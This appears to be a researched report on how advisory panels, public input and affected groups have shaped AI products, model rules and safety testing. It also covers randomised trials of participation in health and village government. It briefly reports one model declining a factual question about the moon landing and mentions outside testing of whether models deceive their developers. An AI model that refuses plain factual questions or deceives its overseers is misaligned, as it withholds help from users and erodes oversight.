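The council's objection therefore failed in January, and by March there were several other sufficient reasons to stop. The first missed deadline, in December, can't have been a response to the objection because it came before the January briefing. The council may have had some influence, since OpenAI said it now wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which is close to what the members had worried about. But employees had raised similar concerns about compulsive use and about chatbots displacing real relationships. The council most likely added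 to the pressure but wasn't necessary to the outcome.

The leak of the council's vote may have mattered more than the vote itself. The Wall Street Journal's report appeared between the early March postponement and the final decision to shelve the feature. After that, employees, investors and journalists knew that OpenAI's chosen advisers had all opposed the plan. The council had no stated right to publish its advice, so if nobody had talked to the newspaper, the company could have launched the feature without the public knowing about the objection.

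OpenAI has so far delayed the feature but not cancelled it, and it is unclear who deserves credit for the delay. In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from the Brazilian news outlet Crítica, reported that the project had no launch date, that ChatGPT still restricted explicit content and that the idea remained open.

There is better evidence that the council influenced features OpenAI wanted its help with. Before the council was formally created, some of its future members advised the company on which parental controls to build first and on the distress alerts for parents. OpenAI credits them with the alerts' caring tone. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which OpenAI published a month after the January dispute, also credits members with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These are the company's own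 accounts, and it hasn't published the earlier drafts that would let anyone check them. They are believable, though, because rewording an alert takes a company little effort.

Nobody has reported a similar consultation with adults who wanted the erotic mode, or with teenagers who could have explained how they would get around the age check. The council's unanimity is less conclusive than it seems, because clinical expertise cannot determine how much risk of emotional dependence an adult may choose to run or how much privacy a teenager should have.

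The council also appears to have shrunk. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* listed eight members when the council formed, but by June 2026 OpenAI's announcement named only six. It no longer included Sara Johansen of Stanford or Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, although it still carried its October 2025 date and described the members as the initial group. There is no evidence that the two resigned over the erotic mode, and people leave advisory bodies for many ordinary reasons. OpenAI could prevent speculation by stating in the announcement who left and when.

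### Axon's ethics board and face recognition

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its eleven members were experts in fields such as computer science, privacy, civil liberties and law enforcement, and at least one came from an affected community. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) explains that the board advised on products but did not approve them. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings.

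The board could send written questions to Axon's engineers, and it reported that the company had never refused a request for information. In return, members signed confidentiality agreements that covered products in development. These agreements were one reason several civil rights advocates declined to join.

A coalition of 42 organisations had already written to the board about its composition. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Axon AI Ethics Board*, the coalition argued that an ethics process would not be legitimate unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed neighbourhoods, including people who had been harmed by the police or imprisoned. It also called live face recognition on body cameras unethical, whatever the safeguards.

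The board considered face recognition first. It supported police using software that detects a face, or finds the same face again later in a video, to blur bystanders before releasing footage. It was much more worried about software that matches a face to a name, because this software was less accurate for women, young people and people of colour, and a false match can lead an officer to confront an innocent person. In June 2019 the board asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. The Policing Project, the New York University centre that organised the board's meetings, reported in its *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* that Axon agreed.

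This was only a partial success, because the recommendation didn't stop a product that was on its way. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, although it was following the research and doing some of its own. Outside pressure was also strong. The coalition had sent its letter, and later in 2019 California passed a law that banned face recognition on police body cameras for three years.

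The board obtained a public promise from Axon. This was worth something, because a company can quietly change its plans but has to explain going back on a public promise. But the promise was narrower than the board's request. Axon said that it would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", and that research should continue.

The board believed it had also changed which products Axon developed. Outsiders can't check this because members had to keep information about products that Axon never brought to market secret. The agreement hid the cases where the board might have had the most influence. Axon could have solved this by letting members publish a short description of each abandoned product, without technical details, after a year or two.

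Smaller changes are easier to trace. Axon trained its employees on unconscious bias at the board's suggestion. It also began sending briefings before meetings, after members complained that presentations left too little time for discussion.

### The Taser drone

In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, board members heard that Axon was about to announce a far more ambitious plan to put Taser drones and surveillance cameras in schools. They begged the company to hold back, but Axon announced the plan on 2 June. Within days, Axon paused the project and nine of the board's twelve members resigned.

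The vote had no influence on the announcement, since Axon responded to the panel's rejection by proposing something bigger. The effect of the resignations is harder to assess, because they came at almost the same time as the pause and amid wide public criticism, which might have led Axon to pause anyway. The resignations probably helped, because a company can't dismiss people it chose and briefed for years as uninformed, the way it can with outside critics.

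Any adviser can resign, whatever the panel's mandate, but only once. The members who left lost access to Axon's engineers and the chance to comment on its next product.

Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which draws more on community leaders and people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. This brought its membership somewhat closer to what the 42 organisations had asked for in 2018. But the new council reviews only a limited list of products, a narrower scope than the expert board had.

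In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 names. Up to 50 officers took part. Axon described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, one of the members who resigned in 2022, criticised the company for going ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny.

The 2019 promise had lasted about six years. Axon can fairly reply that it was never permanent. The board had said that police should not use face recognition until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for everyone, and the technology has improved a great deal since then. But the board no longer existed to decide whether it had improved enough. A panel that gives conditional advice should therefore say who will judge whether the developer has met the condition, and how. For face matching, the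 judge could have been an independent laboratory that tested the technology on footage from moving cameras in poor light and published error rates for each demographic group.

### Wikipedia's editors and the AI summaries

Wikipedia's editors had less formal power over AI products than any of these panels, but they stopped one within days. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries on the mobile site. Readers could open a simplified summary above an article, labelled as unverified.

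Almost all of the volunteer editors who responded on a public discussion page were hostile. Some wrote only "Yuck". Others argued that Wikipedia's reputation depends on people checking what it publishes, and that error-prone software shouldn't have the most prominent place on the page. The Foundation paused the trial and said it was still interested in making articles easier to read, but would not introduce summaries without involving editors.

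The editors' objections fairly clearly meet the test of influence. The Foundation had a specific plan and changed course almost immediately after editors objected. No investor had complained, no regulator had stepped in and no experiment had failed. Most of the press coverage came after the pause. It's hard to think of another reason the trial would have stopped that week.

The Foundation depends on the editors, even though they had no seats on a panel and no veto. They write the encyclopedia without pay, and the Foundation couldn't afford to replace them if many left. Volunteer administrators can also change parts of the site's code. In 2014, administrators of the German-language Wikipedia tried to switch off a new image viewer that the Foundation had introduced. The Foundation then created a permission called "superprotect" that stopped them from changing that code. Editors were furious,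 and the Foundation removed the permission the following year. Foundation staff who remembered that dispute had a good reason to avoid another.

A benefits claimant has no such power, because Amsterdam can score her application whether or not she cooperates. ChatGPT's users can leave, but one person's departure makes no difference to OpenAI. The editors' position was more like that of the Scandinavian unions.

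But the summaries were meant for readers rather than editors. Someone who can't follow an article on kidney disease might have welcomed a plain paragraph at the top, even one with a warning label, but such readers seldom visit Wikipedia's discussion pages. The editors who commented were a small, self-selected fraction of all editors, and they had an interest in keeping human writing at the top of the page. By stopping the trial, they also kept the Foundation from finding out whether readers would use the summaries or be misled by them.

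The Foundation could have given both editors and readers a say. Editors could have chosen the articles, corrected the summaries and removed any they couldn't make accurate. A random sample of readers could then have read either the summary or the ordinary introduction and answered a few questions about the subject, to test whether the summaries helped them understand it.

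## Experiments that put public and affected-group input into models and safety tests

Amsterdam's participation council commented on a model that engineers had already built. In other projects, developers have used ordinary people's opinions to train a model or test its safety. This can make the public's influence easier to measure, because researchers can train one model with their input and another without it, then compare how the two behave.

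A statement from a participant, such as "AI should be respectful", has to go through several steps before it affects what a chatbot says, and the developer makes choices at every step.

| Step | What happens | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | People write statements, vote on them or rate a model's answers | Whom to ask and what to show them |
| Aggregation | Researchers combine the responses | How much agreement is enough, and what to do about dissent |
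| Conversion | Researchers turn the result into rules, or into examples of better and worse answers | How to word the rules and which to leave out |
| Use | Engineers train a model on the result, or staff edit the company's written policy on model behaviour | How much the input counts against the company's other aims |
| Testing | Researchers measure how the model behaves | Which tests to run and who judges the answers |

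Participants usually take part only in collection, so a developer can consult a thousand people and still decide much of the outcome itself.

### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented attempt to train a model on public input is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The project's paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), describes a sample of 1,002 adults chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't match it by race because they depended on a survey company's demographic data. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

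Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing rules. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything. Many of today's models can send emails, so a developer would now have to decide whether the model should report illegal activity.

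The researchers chose among the 275 statements using a score that rewards agreement across groups. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score was the share of one group expected to agree with it multiplied by the share of the other. A statement backed by 95 percent of the larger group and 30 percent of the smaller one would have the support of more than 70 percent of participants but score only about 0.29, below the cut-off of 0.723.

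*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly fair, because the formula lets a large minority block a statement it dislikes. But it protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to group them together. Screen-reader users scattered across both groups, for example, would not be protected.

The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing rules, which the company calls a constitution. These contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the public's 95 highest-scoring ideas. They wanted the two sets to be of similar length so that the training method, which they hadn't adjusted, would work on both.

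The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model uses such instructions to choose between pairs of answers, and engineers train the chatbot to prefer the chosen ones. The model had no instructions for handling conflicts between principles, such as between being friendly and being objective when a user asks whether her poem is good.

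### What the public's rules changed

For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on Anthropic's published constitution. They kept everything else the same, including the data, settings and random seeds, so differences between the models should come from the rules. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid.

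| Test | Model with the public's rules | Model with Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The model with the public's rules also showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle that the chatbot should be accessible to disabled people.

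Raters found the public's model slightly less harmless than Anthropic's version, and the difference was just large enough to be statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes the two models as equivalent on helpfulness and harmlessness. (The paper's table of scores labels this row "Harmfulness", but the text treats a higher score as better.) The ratings work like those in chess, so the 22-point gap means that raters would prefer Anthropic's version about 53 percent of the time. The difference is small, but anyone citing the fall in bias should mention it too.

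The public's model also gave answers slightly less like Americans' political opinions than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People can reasonably want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are. The public's model answered factual questions more readily. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

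This is good evidence that the public's rules changed the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that public participation itself reduced the bias. The public's list also had fewer repeated ideas and more positive wording, either of which might have helped. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a third model on rules that Anthropic's staff wrote in the same style.

Huang and colleagues also did not directly measure whether the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated this. The participants never tried the finished model, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised it as what they asked for.

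The project had a small effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

Voting on rules is only one way to collect people's values. *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial, funded by OpenAI, in which 500 Americans considered how a chatbot should handle divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The organisers arranged participants' values in a "moral graph", which is meant to show which values people consider wiser in a given situation. The graph could help resolve conflicts between principles, which the list of rules left the model to settle.

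### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge a chatbot's answers rather than write rules for it (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third of them lived in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed five to 20 invented requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, gave their reasons and wrote criteria for a good answer.

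OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

It is hard to tell how far the 80 percent figure reflects public approval of the Model Spec. If it counts choices between pairs of answers, random choices would agree half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from human preferences during earlier training, so it might have agreed with participants without reading the Spec. OpenAI could check this by removing the Spec and measuring how much agreement falls.

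OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted new wording. In the other, an AI system looked for patterns, proposed edits and tested whether they increased agreement with participants. The AI system could handle far more responses, but it missed some of what people meant. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the AI system had overlooked.

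Staff then reviewed the proposals, taking account of safety policy, changes already planned and whether a model could follow the new rule. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the exercise, gives an example of each outcome:

| Subject | Decision | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted | The new wording makes clear that the chatbot may write it whatever the topic, politician or party |
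| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Many participants wanted more of it, but OpenAI feared political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Many participants supported it, and OpenAI already intended to allow it, but wanted more research and safeguards |

The adopted change clarified an existing permission, since the old wording allowed persuasive political content if it didn't exploit people's particular characteristics. Allowing tailored political messages would have been a much bigger change. OpenAI had a sensible reason to refuse, because someone judging a single conversation can't see the effect of a million such messages. But it could have explained this risk to participants and asked them again, as organisers of deliberative polls do. It also didn't show them its final proposals.

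The result on erotica has the same weakness. OpenAI points out that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Those two concerns were the main reasons OpenAI's well-being council opposed the feature five months later. The two groups may have disagreed less than it seems, because they were answering different questions.

The exercise changed the design by changing a written rule. It had no control group, and OpenAI didn't report comparing models trained on the old and new wording, so the exercise doesn't show whether the chatbot behaved differently afterwards.

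### From rankings to reasons in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI published the criteria that participants had written and rated. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting opinions. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should avoid religious commentary under one criterion and include relevant Islamic context under another. The short version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request that are meant to be compatible.

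Choosing four criteria favours the most common views, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't always remove conflicts either. When a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the short version requires the model both to avoid personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A religious parent might see the second requirement as an opinion. Because the criteria are public, anyone who objects to one can remove it and recalculate a model's score, which isn't possible with only a ranking.

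The scoring formula for the full version also gives less weight to participants' own ideas. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants never saw the criteria others wrote, so each of those had one rater and a multiplier of one. A criterion that OpenAI supplied and 16 people rated has a multiplier of two, so it counts twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same average rating.

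To test the scores, OpenAI asked 982 people, including 685 from the original study, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. The scores were a poor guide to individual preferences. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking fairly well, getting about three-quarters of pairs in the right order.

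Hitzig and colleagues also scored five models from the GPT-5 family. An internal version that complied more readily with harmful requests scored lowest, so the criteria capture something about safety. The researchers present the scores as a tool for diagnosing a model's behaviour and warn that a higher score isn't always better.

OpenAI's staff still decide what to do with public input. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), any employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final version. They consider public feedback among other things, which makes this consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

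Even an adopted change may take time to reach users. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind new wording and can't cover every situation. In March it released tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Spec. Researchers could run similar tests before and after a change the public requested.

### Who rates a conversation as safe

Developers also use people's judgements to test whether a model is safe. Most such tests use only three to five raters per conversation. If one person in five would find an answer harmful, there is about a 51 percent chance that none of three randomly chosen raters would.

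Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more raters in *DICES Dataset*. They recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups, and excluded 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In-house safety experts also rated the conversations.

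The experts' label differed from the majority view of the other raters in 34 percent of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30 percent, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. A developer that replaced its experts with a majority vote of the public would have passed many more conversations as safe. One likely reason for the difference is that the experts write the guidelines for raters, so they are better at spotting a breach. But a majority vote also hides objections. A third of the raters' individual judgements were "unsafe", and some of those raters were outvoted.

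Raters' backgrounds also affect how they judge a model's answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. When several people rated the same answer, they gave different ratings about 85 percent of the time.

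The researchers then trained separate models on ratings from different groups and repeated this with seven underlying models. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved the toxicity results by 3.4 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' improved emotional awareness by 5.0 points. These comparisons are well controlled because each group supplied the same number of ratings. However, a toxicity score also depends on how toxicity is defined, and the groups disagree about that.

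How the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on the majority's verdict. A developer could therefore recruit a diverse group of raters and then lose much of the benefit by keeping only the majority's verdict. Ratings also varied a lot among men and among women, so one woman on a testing team can't represent women in general.

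Some researchers have tried using models to imitate people from different groups, which would be much cheaper than recruiting them. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) gave three models demographic profiles and had them rate the safety of various prompts. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared this kind of imitation with real people's ratings of AI-generated images. The correlation was 0.23, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. That is higher than the 0.02 for models without demographic information, but far too low for models to replace people.

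Models can still help a developer find possible safety problems. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), AI judges rated the safety of a chatbot's advice on health and money, with and without information about the user. Without that information, the judges overestimated how safe the advice was for highly vulnerable users. For moderately vulnerable people asking about health, the gap between the two sets of ratings was about one point on a seven-point scale. These results are a good reason to ask real users, who might disagree with the AI judges.

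### Testers who know the harm

The closest evidence that affected people find failures that others miss comes from studies that compare them with another group. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Goyal and colleagues, who compared Black and LGBTQ raters with people in neither group and found statistically significant differences in what they rated as toxic. Different ratings don't prove that the affectedraters found failures that the others missed.

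In a 2023 study by Gadiraju and colleagues, 56 disabled people tested a chatbot in 19 focus groups. They rarely found its answers blatantly offensive, but they recognised subtler stereotypes that a filter for insults would miss, such as treating a disabled person's ordinary life as an inspiration to others. No group of non-disabled people did the same exercise, so the study can't show how many of these problems they would have caught.

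Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people and had AI models and human participants rate their toxicity. The models rated the comments as less toxic than disabled participants did. This matters for safety testing because developers increasingly use models to judge other models' answers.

Large red-teaming exercises can also draw on local knowledge. Singapore's government and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised one across nine Asian countries in late 2024 and published the results in February 2025. Specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology tested four models in person, and more than 300 other people took part online. They found cultural stereotypes in both English and regional languages. More of the confirmed cases were in regional languages, though the count depends partly on how many prompts people tried in each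 language. A team testing only in English would still have missed many of these answers. The exercise is better evidence for including people who know a language and culture than for including people whom an AI system has harmed.

Parker and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and found many papers on AI for health, but only a few in which people from racial minorities helped decide what the tools should do or whether to build them. Developers of health AI therefore have little evidence about which failures people from these groups would find as testers.

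Companies are opening more of their safety work to outsiders, but these outsiders are often specialists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They are a sensible choice for testing whether a model deceives its developers.

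### Clinicians and conversations about distress

OpenAI's largest published test of how ChatGPT responds to people in distress also used experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work by more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal answers, some advised on the approach, and some rated the models, comparing an updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. OpenAI also ran automated tests that compared the update with the previous version of GPT-5.

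| Subject | Responses clinicians rated | Fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o | Automated score, previous GPT-5 | Automated score, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are fairly good evidence that the newer model's answers were closer to what professionals recommend. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77 percent of responses, so professionals don't always agree on what the chatbot should do. The automated scores measure whether the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, and nearly perfect scores could mean that the guidelines leave something out.

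People who have been suicidal or psychotic could help find what is missing. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good answer, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot says that no outside force can do this, suggests a calming exercise and recommends talking to a professional. Clinicians can judge whether this follows good practice, while someone who has had such beliefs can say whether they would have kept reading after the first sentence or decided that the chatbot was involved.

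The clinicians' ratings did not measure what happened to users. OpenAI also estimated that undesired responses to real users fell by 65 to 80 percent. This is closer to what matters, but it is still a before-and-after comparison of the chatbot's answers, judged by the company's own standards. Better evidence is worth collecting because so many people are involved. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

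The experiments with public input and diverse raters didn't measure harm to users either. Huang et al. and Ali et al. had the strongest comparisons, because they changed the rules or ratings and kept the rest of the training the same, but they evaluated only the models' answers.

A company that releases an update gradually, as many already do, could go further by choosing at random which accounts get it first. It could then ask adults in both groups who had agreed to take part whether they had contacted a helpline or told someone they trust. To learn what affected people add, it would need to compare two updates, one that clinicians designed alone and one that they designed with people who had been through a crisis. The researchers would have to support everyone in the study and stop early if one version was clearly doing worse.

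## Controlled trials of participation in health and local government

Nobody could observe whether Amsterdam would still have dropped its fraud detector, or OpenAI its erotic mode, without the panels that objected. Researchers in medicine and village government have addressed this problem by giving some patients, clinics or villages a form of participation and comparing them with others that had none or a weaker form. If researchers assign the groups at random, a large difference between them afterwards is probably due to the participation. Such comparisons are rare for AI panels and for most standing committees. The FDA, for example, doesn't run a second committee without patient representatives to see what the representatives add.

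### Patients who help to recruit patients

Clinical trials often recruit too few volunteers. In one large British funding programme, only 56 percent of trials meet their original recruitment target. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) pooled studies that tested whether involving patients or the public raises the share of people who enrol.

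The main analysis combined seven randomised studies in which patients or lay people helped write or deliver the information given to potential volunteers. In one, a focus group of Gulf War veterans edited the information sheet for a trial of treatments for veterans' illnesses. On average, involvement multiplied the odds of enrolling by 1.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.34. If 100 out of 1,000 patients would normally enrol, involvement would add about 14 more, with a plausible range of one to 30.

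The effect is small, and patients' input may not account for all of it. Most of the programmes combined that input with other changes, such as help from graphic designers. Among the randomised studies, only the study of the veterans' focus group tested involvement by itself, and the focus group made no significant difference to enrolment.

Crocker and colleagues found that involvement multiplied the odds of enrolling by 3.14 when at least one of the people involved had lived experience of the condition, as a patient or carer, and by 1.07 when none did. Taken literally, if 100 in 1,000 people would enrol without involvement, about 259 would enrol in the first case and about 106 in the second.

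That result matters to anyone who wants claimants or teenagers on an AI panel, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the main finding. To get it, the researchers had to add 12 non-randomised studies, all with a serious or critical risk of bias. They were also comparing different studies, and those that involved people with the condition may have differed in other ways that helped recruitment. Crocker and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

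Two of the non-randomised studies had opposite results from recruiting through churches, which suggests that the details can matter a lot. In Arizona, Catholic church partners, some of them at high risk of diabetes themselves, designed and ran their own recruitment for a diabetes-prevention trial among Mexican Americans. The odds of enrolling were about 13 times as high as with the researchers' methods. In Michigan, churches did worse than the health system at recruiting African Americans with diabetes. The researchers suspected that people didn't want fellow churchgoers to know about their illness. A teenager might have the same worry about a council member from her own school.

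Enrolment is also the researchers' goal, and some patients could reasonably decide not to join a trial after reading a clearer leaflet. None of the studies tested the effect of involving patients in choosing the research question or designing the trial, where they could change the most. The evidence was too limited to show whether involvement keeps people in a trial once they have joined.

A newer review, *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services* (Wiles, Kay and colleagues, 2022), covers more kinds of decision and includes 23 randomised trials with 136,265 participants. In four large trials, members of the public helped to develop and deliver care for pregnant women, and fewer newborn babies died, though the mothers' death rate did not fall. In other trials, patients' input made leaflets more relevant and easier to understand. There was also some evidence that patients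 name a broader range of priorities than professionals do, which supports the argument that affected people know things experts miss. Wiles and colleagues rated the trials' risk of bias as moderate or high.

Reports of impact are much more common than trials. *Data Sources and Analytic Approaches Used to Evaluate the Impact* (2026) randomly sampled 100 studies of patient involvement in child health research, and 67 reported an effect on the research process. But the sample came from reviews about impact, so it can't show how often involvement makes a difference.

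### Voting on village projects in Indonesia

Changing who takes part can also change how people feel about a decision without changing the decision much. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports a test of this in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for money to build infrastructure such as roads and water systems. Each village proposed one general project and one that only women chose.

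Villages normally chose projects at meetings, which about 48 people attended out of an average population of 2,200. Most attendees were officials or representatives. Olken randomly assigned some villages to hold a direct vote instead, and 79 percent of eligible adults took part. Small local meetings drew up the list of possible projects in both groups, so the main difference was who made the final choice.

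The vote hardly changed what kind of general project villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59 percent of the choices in voting villages and 61 percent in the others. Locations changed somewhat more, and villagers cared a lot about location because a road two kilometres away was of little use to them. Women's projects moved towards poorer parts of the village, but the kinds of project chosen were closer to what village leaders preferred. This was possibly because leaders had more control over nominations in the poorer areas, and poor women had little say over what was on the ballot.

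Satisfaction rose far more. The share of villagers who said the chosen project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, and overall satisfaction with the programme rose by 13 points. More people also said they would contribute labour. They gave these answers before anything had been built, and only about a quarter of the general projects later received funding.

Olken gives two good reasons to think that the voting itself made people more satisfied. The increase in satisfaction remained when he controlled for the type of project and whether it was in the respondent's own part of the village. For the women's project, where only women could vote, only women became clearly more satisfied.

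This strongly supports the psychological part of the argument from legitimacy. But the villagers' votes were binding on what their village proposed, so the experiment doesn't show that people would be equally pleased with a survey that a company could ignore. It also compared two forms of participation, a meeting and a vote, and had no villages where officials decided alone.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

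Reducing child mortality is a much harder test of participation than raising satisfaction. In 2004, Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson began a trial around 50 rural clinics in Uganda, where about half the staff were absent on a typical day. In 25 randomly chosen communities, residents received a report card on their clinic's performance and agreed with its staff on a plan to improve it. After a year, mortality among children under five was 26 percent lower in these communities than in the other 25, and their clinics were treating 20 percent more outpatients.

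The improvement seems to have lasted. Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* that mortality among under-fives was still 23 percent lower more than four years after the programme began. But they studied the same 50 communities, so any chance difference between the two groups could have lasted too.

The same researchers tried a cheaper programme in the areas around 25 other clinics, with meetings and action plans but no report cards, and it had little effect. The action plans suggest a reason: residents and staff without figures on their own clinic mostly asked for things others would have to provide, such as more money from higher authorities, while those with figures concentrated on problems they could fix themselves, such as absent staff, opening hours and waiting times. This trial was small and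 could reliably have detected only a fall in deaths of about 40 percent or more, so it may have missed a moderate benefit.

In *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*, Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018) re-analysed the first trial's data and confirmed that the programme had changed how staff behaved and how much people used the clinics. But only a new trial could show whether the programme would work again.

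Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, report a trial that copied the original as closely as possible. It began in 2014 and covered 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. Residents received report cards comparing their centre with the district average. About 100 people attended a typical community meeting, residents and staff signed a joint agreement, and organisers returned every six months to check progress.

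Twenty months later, child mortality was no lower than in the comparison areas. People used the centres no more than before and did no more to monitor staff. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects on these outcomes. Care improved slightly. For example, patients were 2.3 percentage points more likely to say that staff had explained their diagnosis clearly, and centres were less likely to run out of important drugs. Patients were also a little more satisfied, though their health was no better.

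Raffler and colleagues think the difference between the trials is mostly due to how bad conditions were at the start. In 2004, 117 of every 1,000 Ugandan children died before the age of five, but by 2014 the figure was 59. When many sick children never see a nurse, persuading families to use the clinic can save lives, and there is less to gain once most of them already go. Similar trials elsewhere broadly fit this explanation:

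| Place and starting year | Deaths under five per 1,000 births at the start | Did people use clinics more? | Did child mortality fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Yes | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | Yes | Yes |

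(For Uttar Pradesh, Raffler and colleagues list no effect on child mortality in their table but mention an effect in their introduction.) The pattern also appears within the 2014 trial, where mortality did fall around the health centres that had the highest rates beforehand. But the six trials took place in five countries and differ in many other ways, and the first was small enough that chance may have exaggerated its effect.

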